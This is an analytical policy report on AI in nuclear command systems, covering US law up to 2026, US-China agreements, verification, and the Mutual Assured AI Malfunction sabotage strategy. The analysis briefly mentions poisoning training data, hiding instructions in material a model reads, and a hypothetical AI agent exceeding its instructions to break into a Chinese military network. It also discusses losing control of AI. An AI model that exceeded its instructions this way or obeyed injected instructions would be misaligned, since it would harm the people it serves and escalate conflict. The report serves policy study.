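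A Pentagon official told NOTUS that responsibility for using AI lawfully rests with the operator and the chain of command, "not within the software itself" (*The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate*). Assigning responsibility this way doesn't ensure that the person held responsible had a real choice.

### American law and policy in late 2026

The broadest American promise is in the Biden administration's 2022 Nuclear Posture Review, which committed the United States to keep a human in the loop for "all actions critical to informing and executing" a president's decision to start or stop using nuclear weapons. The word "informing" matters because it includes choosing which options a president sees. According to ChinaTalk's *Nukes and AI*, the drafters put the commitment in a paragraph about unintended escalation. The Trump administration repeated the promise in slightly different words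 in May 2026.

Congress used narrower wording in Section 1638 of the National Defense Authorization Act (NDAA) for fiscal year 2025, the annual law on defence policy. Under that section, AI should not compromise the principle of requiring "positive human actions in execution of decisions ...". *FY2025 NDAA, Section 1638*, an entry in AGORA, a database of AI laws, adds that AI should not undermine nuclear safeguards or alter how the military validates command messages. In the example, reading out the codes is a positive human action, so the software that narrowed the list would probably comply.

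Section 1638 was already law by June 2025. Encode, a campaign group that helped to draft the section, calls it the first American policy on AI in nuclear command, control and communications (NC3) in its statement *U.S. Sets Historic AI Policy for Nuclear Weapons in FY2025 NDAA*. The Federation of American Scientists (FAS) was therefore too sweeping when it reported that month that there was "no existing government guidance" to manage or constrain AI in NC3. But FAS was right that officials had no agreed way to judge a proposal to use AI in NC3, or to compare it with a change that didn't involve AI.

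Congress has since ordered some general rules. The Congressional Research Service's *Cyber and Artificial Intelligence Provisions in the FY2026 National Defense Authorization Act* (2026) describes a security policy for all the Pentagon's AI, covering dangers such as corrupted training data. A new team must also write department-wide standards for testing AI models and judging their performance. These measures should cover AI in NC3, but they include no test specific to it.

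The president's main directive on military and intelligence uses of AI is the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), issued on 5 June. Small Wars Journal's *Speed Over Caution* (2026) calls it a shift from putting governance first to putting speed first. The directive requires AI to be reliable and controllable, but its public text never mentions nuclear weapons. It also cancelled a Biden memorandum "and associated guidance". That guidance had explicitly banned agencies from using AI to remove the human in the loop from a president's nuclear decisions. The United States may therefore now have fewer clear rules on this point than at the end of 2024, although a classified annex might fill the gap.

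NSPM-11 gave the Pentagon 90 days to update Directive 3000.09, its policy on autonomous weapons. The directive requires "appropriate levels of human judgment" but doesn't clearly define them. In the week of the deadline, *Trump's AI mandate*, an opinion piece in the Washington Examiner, was still urging the Pentagon to build human control into the systems themselves. The update could also settle whether the directive covers software that advises. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* argues that software that combines sensor data and selects targets should itself count as a weapon system.

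Nuclear policy may also change. The Pentagon has begun a review to give the president more nuclear options, which includes re-examining the guidance on using the weapons, according to Breaking Defense's *Pentagon wants ‘expanding options’ for nuclear weapons, officials say* (2026).

A stronger legal limit was still only a proposal in early December. The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026) describes a Senate committee's draft of the 2027 NDAA, which would ban AI from any decision to launch or detonate a nuclear weapon. The draft omits a ban on using AI to target nuclear weapons, which Senator Kirsten Gillibrand had proposed separately. *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization* (Cooper and Burke, 2026) noted in October that the House had passed its own version. A new text dated 8 December,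 the U.S. House of Representatives' *Michael D. Rogers National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026), was still a bill, and the final law may not keep the committee's wording.

The table applies these rules to the software that cut 40 options to three.

| Rule | Standing | Would it restrict the software? |
|---|---|---|
| Human-in-the-loop promise of 2022, repeated in 2026 | Policy that a president can change | Yes, if "informing" includes choosing which options to show |
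| Section 1638 | Law, but only a statement of policy | Probably not, since a person still gives the order |
| Directive 3000.09 | Pentagon policy, with an update ordered | Only if the software counts as a weapon system |
| Senate committee's draft | Proposal | The launch ban wouldn't, but rules on keeping records might |
| Gillibrand's bill | Proposal | Yes, if the software chose nuclear targets |

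### Congress, independent testers and the courts

Reporting to Congress is meant to stop the Pentagon from gradually extending AI's role without anyone outside noticing. Congress can demand detailed reporting on nuclear programmes. The Federation of American Scientists' (FAS) *What's New for Nukes in the New NDAA?* says the 2026 National Defense Authorization Act requires the Air Force to track the B-21 bomber's progress in six-month steps and the government's chief auditor to check the report. FAS's overview of the act's nuclear provisions lists no comparable requirement for AI in nuclear command, control and communications (NC3).

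Reporting requirements can also achieve very little. The 2026 act created a committee of senior officials to guide the Pentagon's strategy on advanced AI. LawAI, a legal research institute, points out that the committee has no staff or budget of its own and may meet only three or four times before its report is due in January 2027. Its busy members may be tempted to delegate the work to subordinates with less authority.

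Independent testers can find faults that a system's developers have missed or have reason to play down. The Senate draft would have the Pentagon's operational test office check that AI systems work against enemies who adapt, but the Pentagon has asked to cut that office's budget by two-thirds. The Nuclear Threat Initiative's fail-safe reviews would go further and examine the whole nuclear system for ways it could cause an accidental or unauthorised launch. But a review covers the system as it is on one date, and the next model could make its findings obsolete within months.

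In the United States, a special court approves some kinds of intelligence surveillance, and committees in both houses of Congress question the intelligence agencies in secret. The court mainly protects Americans from unlawful spying. Such spying becomes easier when software can search far more messages than people could read. The court's judges usually hear only the government's side, and a judge who approves the rules for collecting messages may never learn how software later ranks those messages. In *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026), the privacy group EPIC complains that NSPM-11 only "pays lip service" to civil liberties.

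Courts can do little about the intelligence mistakes that matter most in a nuclear crisis. Software that misinterprets a Chinese general's phone call violates no American's rights, so the error is unlikely to reach a judge. The congressional committees could investigate, but only if an agency reported the error to them or someone leaked it. The 2026 act offers a more practical check by directing intelligence agencies to set testing standards for common uses of publicly available models in classified work.

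### Limits set by AI companies

An AI company can restrict what the military does with its models by writing limits into the contract or training the model to refuse. Such limits could matter if a government abandoned its own rules. The Federation of American Scientists' *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Risks* (2026) summarises a February 2026 roundtable whose participants wanted companies to set voluntary "redlines" against giving AI the authority to launch nuclear weapons. Later that month, Anthropic faced a Pentagon deadline in a dispute over safeguards on its models.

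NSPM-11 weakens the companies' position. Agencies must make sure that no company can block, disable or secretly alter an AI system that American forces depend on. They must also end contracts with companies that repeatedly act against the memorandum's policies, although they can grant exceptions of up to a year. The worry is reasonable, because a supplier that switched off warning software during a war could do great harm. But the wording is broad enough to also discourage limits that both sides accept before the software enters service, which carry no such risk.

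Even without NSPM-11, the government could easily get around a company's limits by buying from a competitor or running an open-weight model on its own computers. A company may also be unable to see how the military uses its model on a classified network, so it might not find out if the military violated its limits.

### What is known of China and Russia

China and Russia have published principles but very little about how they apply them. In a white paper of November 2025, China called it essential that people "take the ultimate responsibility" and keep the relevant weapons under human control. Taking responsibility is a weaker requirement than keeping a person in the loop, since a leader could accept responsibility for a system that then acted by itself. Russia told the 2026 review conference of the Non-Proliferation Treaty that human judgement plays a decisive role in its nuclear forces,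 under strict oversight by its top leaders. It opposes putting "meaningful human control" into international agreements because international law doesn't define the term. That is a fair criticism, but leaving the term out also leaves Russia free to decide what control means.

Su and colleagues write that in China the term NC3 refers mainly to command-and-control software, while the American definition covers a much wider set of infrastructure. A Chinese promise about AI in NC3 could therefore leave out early-warning sensors that an American one would include.

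Neither country has a court or legislature that can publicly challenge its leaders over nuclear weapons. The main internal check is probably the leaders' own wish to keep control. China's white paper gives preventing "unauthorized actions" as a reason for human control, and a leader who worries about disobedient officers has similar reasons to distrust software. This check would not stop a leader who wanted automation.

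### A test for AI in nuclear systems

The most detailed plan for filling the gap in American guidance is the Federation of American Scientists' policy memo *Develop a Risk Assessment Framework for AI Integration into Nuclear Weapons*. Five bodies would jointly write a standard risk assessment: two Pentagon policy offices, US Strategic Command, the Pentagon's research agency DARPA, and the agency that maintains American warheads. The assessment would cover three main risks.

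- **Confabulation**, when a model confidently presents something false. Testers would use realistic conditions and data, some of it secret.
- **Poor oversight by people.** Testers would watch operators use the AI while tired, distracted or under pressure.
- **Weak security.** Testers would attack the system with known methods, such as corrupting its training data or hiding instructions in the material it reads.

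Software that models how warheads age would face lighter scrutiny than software that warns of attack. Strategic Command and the Pentagon's chief AI office would carry out the assessments. The Nuclear Weapons Council, through which the defence and energy departments manage the arsenal, has no members who specialise in AI, so the AI office and DARPA would also join it.

Testing tired operators is the memo's best idea, since a test of the software alone would miss automation bias. The weakness is that Strategic Command would help write the rules, apply them and then use the systems that passed. The memo also sets no pass mark and gives nobody the power to reject a system. FAS's 2025 workshop report adds a useful first step of checking whether simpler technology or a change in doctrine would bring the same benefit at less risk.

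### Engineering safeguards

The simplest safeguard is to keep AI out of the most sensitive functions, above all launch authority. Participants in the 2025 workshop also discussed air gaps, which isolate a computer from other networks so that an AI agent can't spread. But information still has to cross the gap, because a warning model needs sensor data and officers need its alerts. Participants in the 2026 roundtable warned of "function creep". A program that predicts when missiles need repair could start to estimate which ones are ready to fire, and then which strike plans would work, without anyone deciding that AI should help plan a nuclear war.

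AI can also influence a launch decision from outside the nuclear system. Shanahan therefore wants officials to disclose any use of generative AI in assessments that support nuclear options. Disclosure would help a president know what to question, but a summary can lose its disclosure label as it passes between offices.

Using separate AI models to analyze infrared and radar data guards against both raising the same false alarm. This safeguard fails if the two models' developers built on the same commercial model, or if another program merges the two results before an officer sees them.

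Adversarial testing, or red teaming, looks for faults that an enemy could exploit. A model might interpret 99.9% of ordinary signals correctly and still be unsafe, because an enemy would search for one that it misinterprets and send that. Red teams can miss attacks they haven't imagined, and they have to repeat their tests whenever the model changes.

Logs let investigators trace a mistake to its source. The Senate draft would require records of the data and logic behind the choice of targets, and a central collection of failures and near misses. Logs would be most useful after exercises and false alarms, since they cannot undo a launch. In the earlier example, the log would have to include the 37 rejected options, because a record of only the three that the president saw would look normal.

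A stated confidence level helps only if it is calibrated, meaning that about nine in ten alerts marked 90% are correct. Engineers can check calibration for missile launch alerts but not for a judgement that a nuclear war has begun. A screen that showed both confidence levels in the same way would make a guess about war look as well tested as the detection of a launch.

The last safeguard is a fallback that works without AI. In the earlier example of a missile fired from a submarine, faster confirmation by AI gave the president nine minutes to decide instead of six. If the software fails in a crisis, the president has six minutes again. That is safe only if the procedures still work in six minutes and officers have kept practising the manual method.

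### The objection that limits cost time

Strict limits could make a state slower than a rival with fewer limits. NSPM-11 blames earlier administrations for "undue bureaucracy" and says competitors use military AI with little regard for human oversight. INSS's *Decision-Based Artificial Intelligence and the Strategic Reordering of Military*, a US National Defense University publication, argues that forces gain an advantage by moving authority between people and machines as circumstances change. A state that always required a person to approve each step would give up that advantage.

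One panellist at the 2026 roundtable replied that delay can calm a crisis, because it gives diplomats and leaders time to talk and hold back. Each argument is right for some tasks. A missile interceptor that waits for a committee's approval will miss its target, so strict limits there would weaken missile defence. But a country with nuclear-armed submarines safely at sea loses little by taking another hour to decide on nuclear retaliation, and may discover in that time that the alarm was false.

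The objection is stronger for countries with very little warning. In May 2025 India fired BrahMos cruise missiles with AI-based guidance at Pakistan, and one strike hit an air base near Pakistan's nuclear command centres. Su and colleagues cite an adviser to Pakistan's prime minister, who said the country had 30 to 45 seconds to judge whether an incoming missile carried a nuclear warhead. They see this as a significant incentive for Pakistan to use AI to respond faster. But faster software could only have given Pakistan earlier warning of a missile, because radar can't detect what kind of warhead a missile carries.

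## Agreements between rivals and the threat of sabotage

A government gives up less by limiting its own military AI if its rivals accept the same limits. The United States and China have made several joint statements about such limits since 2024, but none is legally binding.

### From Lima to Shenzhen

On 16 November 2024, Joe Biden and Xi Jinping met in Lima during an Asia-Pacific summit and jointly affirmed "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear ..." (Saltini and Pan, *Beyond Human-in-the-Loop*, 2024). This was a change for China, which had previously avoided a direct official pledge on the subject, according to GZERO Media's *China’s nuclear noncommitment*.

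The Lima sentence is a political statement, so either country could drop it without breaking any law. It also applies only to the final decision. The European Leadership Network's *Beyond the Rome Declaration* notes that the two leaders didn't define how the commitment should work in practice. At a minimum, the network wants leaders to know which assessments came from AI, to be able to challenge them, and to have the time and authority to disregard them. The software in the earlier example, which cut a president's 40 options to three, would comply with the Lima wording but probably wouldn't meet the network's conditions, because the president had only six minutes to decide.

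Xi Jinping and Donald Trump discussed AI at the White House in September 2026. Lonergan (2026), in *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?*, quotes both governments' accounts. In the American account, they agreed to hold a "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue", using the Trump administration's term for advanced AI, and to set up "a bilateral communication channel for SI incidents". In the Chinese account, the two countries "can continue their dialogue on AI", and "AI must be kept under human control". The Chinese passages that Lonergan quotes don't mention the channel.

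Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen in November. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told CNBC afterwards that they had reached an understanding on military AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). *Trump and Xi Agree Humans Must Stay in Control of Military AI* (Faisal, 2026) quotes him as saying, "Humans should always be involved in any military decisions that SI makes". Bessent added that AI should not be "autonomous for major military actions".

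The Shenzhen understanding on AI goes further than the Lima statement because it covers conventional attacks. It is also vaguer, since a person can be involved in a decision without controlling it, and nobody has said which actions count as major. Voice of America reported that no written statement released after the talks mentions the understanding. *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) notes that neither side has explained how it would work. In the same city that week, the two leaders and Putin did state in writing that a nuclear war must never be fought. For now, the AI understanding is best treated as one official's account of a conversation.

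### Seven governments out of nine

By the Arms Control Association's count, seven of the nine nuclear-armed states have affirmed human control in some form: the United States, Russia, China, Britain, France, India and Pakistan. The other two are Israel, which doesn't officially acknowledge having nuclear weapons, and North Korea. In 2022 North Korea announced that if an attack endangered its nuclear command, "a nuclear strike shall be launched automatically and immediately". The Modern War Institute takes this as a sign of interest in full automation, though North Korea may only have meant that officers would have standing orders to fire.

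Russia is the most doubtful of the seven. In January, Schwartz and Horowitz (2026) wrote in *Delegating Destruction* that Russia had made no such pledge. A few months later, Russia stressed the decisive role of human judgement in a statement to the Non-Proliferation Treaty conference, so the case for including it is now stronger. But Russia is also developing Poseidon, a nuclear torpedo that the Modern War Institute describes as fully autonomous.

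Agreements with more members have not attracted the states that matter most. SIPRI (2026), a Swedish research institute, notes that neither China nor India has endorsed the declarations from international summits on responsible military AI. On 4 December 2026, the 75 countries that have committed to abolishing nuclear weapons called on all states with nuclear weapons to keep them under human control. Lederer (2026), in *UN conference warns nuclear nations against AI use*, reports that all nine nuclear-armed states boycotted the meeting.

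Robin Geiss, who heads the UN's disarmament research institute, told the South China Morning Post in July that a global convention on military AI was unrealistic in the present climate. He thought countries broadly agreed on some principles, including that AI should be kept strictly out of nuclear command. That is too optimistic, because the United States already uses rule-based AI to combine early-warning data and is exploring further uses.

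### Confidence-building measures and the hotline precedent

Lonergan argues that the September agreements are confidence-building measures, which are voluntary, non-binding steps that make rivals less likely to misread each other. They aren't arms control, because they don't slow either country's AI development, change the balance between them, or provide for verification or enforcement. She thinks they should be judged by whether they make accidental escalation less likely. Such measures are also easier to adopt in Washington because, as Lawfare points out, they don't need approval from Congress, but the next president can drop them just as easily.

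The best-known precedent is the hotline between Washington and Moscow. During the Cuban missile crisis, official messages took hours to send, decode and translate, so in June 1963 the two governments agreed to set up a direct teleprinter link. On 8 June 1967, during the Arab–Israeli war, Israeli forces attacked an American intelligence ship, the *Liberty*, and American carriers sent aircraft towards it. President Johnson used the hotline to tell Moscow why the aircraft were flying. Soviet commanders might otherwise have thought the United States was joining the war. The hotline gave each side a quick way to explain an alarming action, though it did not limit either side's weapons.

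A channel for AI incidents could do the same if, for instance, an American AI agent exceeded its instructions and broke into a Chinese military network. But Chinese officials have refused such calls before, as they did in February 2023 after a Chinese balloon crossed the United States. Carla Freeman of Johns Hopkins University, quoted in AsiaOne's *US, China security experts propose nuclear-style safeguards for AI risks* (2026), explains that nobody in the Chinese system wants to talk to the Americans until the top leaders have settled on a response, which can take days. The new channel would be more useful if both governments authorised duty officers in advance to acknowledge messages and pass on basic facts.

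The caller might also be lying. Suppose China initially thinks there is a 50% chance that the break-in was deliberate. Washington would call to say it was an accident 90% of the time if that were true, and 60% of the time as a cover story if it were not. After the call, China should still put the chance of a deliberate attack at 40%. Suppose the caller also hands over records of what the agent did, and that a deliberate attacker could forge convincing ones only 5% of the time. The chance of a deliberate attack then falls to about 3%. A hotline is therefore much more useful if the two sides have agreed beforehand on what evidence they would share.

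### Proposals for going further

Since 2019, the Brookings Institution in Washington and Tsinghua University in Beijing have run an unofficial dialogue on AI and national security. In September 2026, two participants published proposals in Brookings' *Advancing human control of military AI*. One of them, Melanie Sisson of Brookings, proposes that only people be able to start AI-enabled cyberattacks on the other country's nuclear command systems or most important infrastructure. The proposal is modest, because each government could still order such an attack, but the victim of an unexplained attack could at least hold a person responsible.

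Tianjiao Jiang of Fudan University in Shanghai proposes that the two governments forbid AI from deciding by itself to use nuclear weapons or attack nuclear command systems. He also proposes protecting energy, finance and healthcare, and creating a military hotline for AI incidents. His most useful suggestion is a shared definition of "meaningful human control", because without one the two governments could use the term for very different amounts of automation.

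Neither government has publicly endorsed these proposals. In a separate paper, Jiang (2026) writes that an earlier unofficial dialogue warned about cyberattacks on nuclear command, but that its points never became official policy. He also describes trust between the two countries on cybersecurity as very low.

Perry World House has begun a project to find measures that China, the United States and other nuclear powers might accept. It doubts that the Cold War model of arms control can work among three nuclear rivals, but sees more room for agreement on AI in nuclear forces. One reason is that companies developed much of the technology, so some of its standards and tests are already public. Governments that would never show each other their warning software might still promise to test it against the same published standard.

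Perry World House expects agreements made now to stay relevant for years because armed forces absorb AI slowly. This is probably right for nuclear command, where much of the equipment is old, but it is less convincing for planning and intelligence software, which the Pentagon wants to update within a month of each new release. An agreement on what people must do, such as confirming every launch order, would last longer than one that named particular AI capabilities.

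Kimball wants the nuclear powers to make a formal, ideally binding commitment to human control and to report regularly on how they use AI in nuclear operations. Independent auditors would check their practices. He also proposes technical talks on "firebreaks", automatic barriers in command systems that would block AI-enabled actions leading towards nuclear use.

Schwartz and Horowitz, whose surveys suggested that automated threats might make opponents back down, propose a binding multilateral ban on automated nuclear launch, which each member would also write into its own law. They also suggest that governments announce in advance that they will impose sanctions or other penalties on any country they catch building an automated launch system.

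One could object that the ban would forbid something few leaders want to do. AI Frontiers' *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might* points out that authoritarian rulers are especially reluctant to give up important decisions, and that in China only the chairman of the Central Military Commission has the authority to launch. If so, the ban would be easier to agree on but less valuable. The governments most tempted to automate would also have the most reason to refuse to sign the ban or to violate it.

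### What inspectors could see

Under New START, inspectors could visit a missile base and count the warheads on a chosen missile. Software is much harder to inspect because operators can change it in minutes and keep any number of copies. The Strauss Center's *Challenges and Opportunities for AI in Military Systems* quotes the political scientist Sheena Greitens, who asks whether promises of human control are credible when AI in nuclear command is so hard to verify.

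Suppose inspectors visited a Russian command post to check that no computer could launch a missile without a person. They could see the launch consoles, the locks that require two officers, and the cables running into the room, and they could watch an exercise. If Russia let them take a digital fingerprint of the approved program, a short code calculated from the whole file, they could return a year later and confirm that the file had not changed. But they couldn't be sure that this program, and not another one kept elsewhere, would control the missiles. Nor could they tell whether the officers would question an alarm or just turn their keys.

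Russia would also have good reason to refuse to let inspectors read its code, because an enemy might find a weakness in it, as Schwartz and Horowitz note. Inspecting physical barriers would reveal less. If launching a missile required someone to turn a key that wasn't connected to any network, inspectors could check the key and its wiring without reading any code. But this would work only for the launch itself, and inspectors still wouldn't know how much AI had shaped the warning or the list of options.

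Fujimoto (2026) argues that experience with chemical, biological and nuclear weapons offers precedents for verifying limits on AI, including ways to separate permitted from banned uses of the same technology. The comparison works best for computing capacity, because a large data centre is as visible from space as a uranium enrichment plant. Outsiders have estimated the capacity of Huawei's site in Horinger from its cooling equipment. But the same chips can run a customer-service chatbot or plan a missile attack, and a satellite could not detect the switch.

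Schwartz and Horowitz concede that compliance with their ban might be impossible to verify, but argue that a public commitment would still make breaking it more costly. Let G be what a state gains by cheating, q the chance that others find out, and C the cost if they do, including sanctions and lost trust. The state does better to keep its promise if

qC > G

Suppose the gain from cheating (G) is 10, the chance of being caught (q) is 10% and the penalty if caught (C) is 50. The expected penalty is 5, which is less than the gain, so the state cheats. If a formal treaty with sanctions announced in advance raises C to 150, the expected penalty rises to 15 and the state complies, even though inspection has not improved. Putting the ban into national law could also raise q, because officials who knew they were breaking the law might refuse to take part or leak the violation. This would work better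 in Britain than in North Korea. A government losing a war might put G at 40, and the treaty would then not stop it.

Verification is also less of a problem for automated threats than for automated retaliation. A government can frighten an opponent with an automated launch system only by announcing that the system exists, and that announcement would break its promise. The ban could therefore make nuclear blackmail harder without any inspections. It would do much less to prevent a secret retaliatory system like the Soviet Perimeter.

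### Mutual Assured AI Malfunction

All these proposals depend on consent, but Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) argue in *Superintelligence Strategy* that rivals will restrain each other without it. If one state sought dominance through AI, the others would sabotage its project before it succeeded, and because every state can expect this, none will try. They call this arrangement Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM) and think it already describes the position of the leading AI powers.

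Rivals would have reason to act against a state building a superintelligence, because that state might be able to dominate them if it controlled the system and might endanger everybody if it lost control. Hendrycks and colleagues are especially worried about an "intelligence recursion", in which AI takes over AI research completely. They imagine 10,000 copies of an AI researcher, each working 100 times as fast as a person. Even if the overall speed-up were only tenfold, a decade of progress would take a year.

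Their escalation ladder starts with spying on developers. The next steps are covert sabotage, such as corrupting training data or making chips fail more often, and then open cyberattacks on data centres and power plants. Physical attacks on the same targets come next, followed by attacks on many data centres or threats against targets unrelated to AI.

The name recalls mutual assured destruction, but the threat works differently. A nuclear power can wait until after an attack and then retaliate. A state relying on MAIM has to act before its rival's project succeeds, because afterwards it may be too late. Three conditions have to hold:

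- **The state has to see the bid coming.** Hendrycks and colleagues think this is easy, since an unpatched flaw in Slack or an iPhone would be enough to spy on most companies. Large data centres are also hard to hide. But speed matters too. If AI made research ten times faster and a rival took three months to notice and decide what to do, the project would by then have made two and a half years of progress at the old rate.
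- **It has to be able to stop the project.** Hendrycks and colleagues argue that nobody can defend a data centre above ground from hypersonic missiles. Building one deep underground could take three to five times as long and bring the total cost to several hundred billion dollars, and saboteurs could still reach it through insiders and networks.
- **Retaliation has to stay limited.** Governments would explain their escalation ladders to each other in advance, build data centres far from cities, and leave alone the ones that only provide everyday services.

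The argument is strongest when it claims that a state can stop a rival's project, because sabotage doesn't have to be perfect. A disarming nuclear strike can fail if a single submarine survives. But if saboteurs disable four-fifths of a developer's computing capacity, a three-month training run would take 15 months on the rest, and that delay may be all the rival needs. Sabotage only causes a delay, though, because the developer can restore the model from a backup, and the saboteurs then have to succeed again against better defences. If AI becomes the best defender of computer networks, a lagging state may find cyberattacks hardest just when it most wants to use them, which would leave missile strikes as its remaining option.

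MAIM is weakest on limiting retaliation. Colossus 2, the largest AI data centre, already breaks the rule about staying away from cities, because it is in Memphis, which has about 600,000 people. A Chinese missile strike on it would be an attack on American soil, which no American president could treat as routine enforcement. The danger would be greater if the same computers also supported the armed forces, since officers might mistake their loss for the start of a larger attack. Jiang's proposals would also conflict with MAIM, because he wants to protect energy infrastructure, while Hendrycks and colleagues include power plants among the targets.

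Covert sabotage avoids most of this danger, but it is a poor deterrent. Hendrycks and colleagues point out that training runs often go wrong for innocent reasons, which gives saboteurs cover. But a developer that blames its failures on bugs won't learn to fear its rivals, and would try again.

### Recognising the threshold

The Modern War Institute doubts that a state would know when to act. In 1949, American and British aircraft carrying paper filters collected radioactive particles from the first Soviet atomic test. Even with that evidence, some senior American officials at first refused to believe the test had happened. No comparable instrument will detect the first superintelligence, and a rival may not realise that AI has begun to improve itself until long afterwards.

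AI's growing role in research strengthens this objection. Software that makes researchers 20% faster is clearly not a bid for world domination, and software that makes them 100 times faster might be, but there is no obvious point between the two where a rival should attack. A developer could stay just below any threshold its rival was willing to enforce, then move a little past it.

A state might also attack the wrong project. Suppose it watches 20 foreign AI projects, one of which is a bid for dominance. Its intelligence service has an 80% chance of flagging that one and a 10% chance of wrongly flagging each of the others. On average it will flag 0.8 real bids and 1.9 harmless projects, so about 70% of flagged projects will be harmless.

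Hendrycks and colleagues argue that states needn't rely on spying alone, because they can use the threat of sabotage to demand inspections. A developer that wants to avoid an attack has a reason to show that its project is harmless. They also suggest that an AI program trusted by both sides could inspect a developer's code and commands on site, then report only whether the project was following the agreed rules, without revealing trade secrets or classified material. They call this idea speculative but increasingly plausible.

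Such inspections would do much to prevent mistaken attacks. If they cut the chance of misjudging a harmless project from 10% to 1%, about four-fifths of the flagged projects would be real bids. They would help less with setting the threshold, because an inspector can only check a rule that the two governments have already agreed on, and the governments would still have to decide how much automated research is too much. Both would also need to trust the inspecting program, which each might suspect the other of tampering with.

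MAIM therefore seems more likely to succeed against a sudden, very large project than against steady progress at several companies at once, which is much closer to how AI is developing.

### What leading and lagging states would accept

The RAND paper *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026) uses game theory to study the race between the United States and China. In its simplest model, both countries grow fastest if they cooperate, but each does better by choosing sabotage, whatever the other does. The invented payoffs below have the same structure, with A's result first.

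| | B cooperates | B sabotages |
|---|---|---|
| A cooperates | 4, 4 | 1, 5 |
| A sabotages | 5, 1 | 2, 2 |

In this model, both countries sabotage each other and end up with payoffs of 2 each, when they could have had 4. Hendrycks and colleagues, by contrast, hope the threat of sabotage will prevent actual sabotage. Root finds that powerful new weapons, repeated encounters and the possibility of a first strike make the rivalry worse. But shared dangers, such as losing control of AI, could create conditions for cooperation.

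Suppose, in the example, that any sabotage leads to a more reckless race, which costs both countries 2 points. If B cooperates, A now gets 4 by cooperating and only 3 by sabotaging. If B sabotages, A still does better by sabotaging, getting 0 instead of −1. A should therefore cooperate if it thinks there is more than a 50% chance that B will. With payoffs like these, a dialogue or an inspection that enforces nothing could still change what the two governments do by changing what each expects of the other.

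Real rivals are not in equal positions, and the state ahead in AI would welcome different limits than the state behind would.

| Limit | For the state ahead | For the state behind |
|---|---|---|
| Ban on automated launch | Costs little if its second strike is secure | May rule out a threat or a safeguard that it wants |
| No autonomous cyberattacks on nuclear command | Slows an attack that it might want in a war | Makes its deterrent safer |
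| Inspection of large AI projects | May expose methods worth stealing | Reveals the leader's progress, but also its own weakness |
| Cap on the most advanced AI | Gives up the chance to extend its lead | Stops the gap from growing, but keeps it in second place |

The country leading in AI has the most to lose from inspections and caps, so it will probably prefer talks, hotlines and promises about nuclear launch. Stokes and Remler (2026) argue that Washington gains from talks on military AI even if they fail, since China would look unreasonable if it walked out. This is a good reason to start talking, but a government concerned mainly with how it looks may not offer much. Perry World House adds that states like to keep their options open while a technology is new, which applies to both leaders and laggards.

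A lagging state has more to gain from limits, but it will suspect the leader of using them to stay ahead. China already argues that AI safety should not become a pretext for technological barriers. It might ask for access to advanced chips in return for inspections, and the United States would then have to decide whether the gain in safety justified strengthening its rival.

Russia has little AI industry to inspect or cap, so it would lose almost nothing by agreeing to limits on frontier models. It would lose more from a ban on automated launch, because nuclear weapons are its main source of influence and it may want to keep its Perimeter system. So far, the United States and China have discussed AI mostly with each other, but a ban between only those two would not cover Russia, the country in Schwartz and Horowitz's scenario.

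The size of the lead may matter as much as who has it. Because the best Chinese open-weight models are only about four months behind, neither government can be certain which of them a limit would favour in five years, and that uncertainty makes equal rules easier to accept. If the gap widened, the leader would have less reason to agree to inspections, and the country behind would have more reason to consider sabotage.
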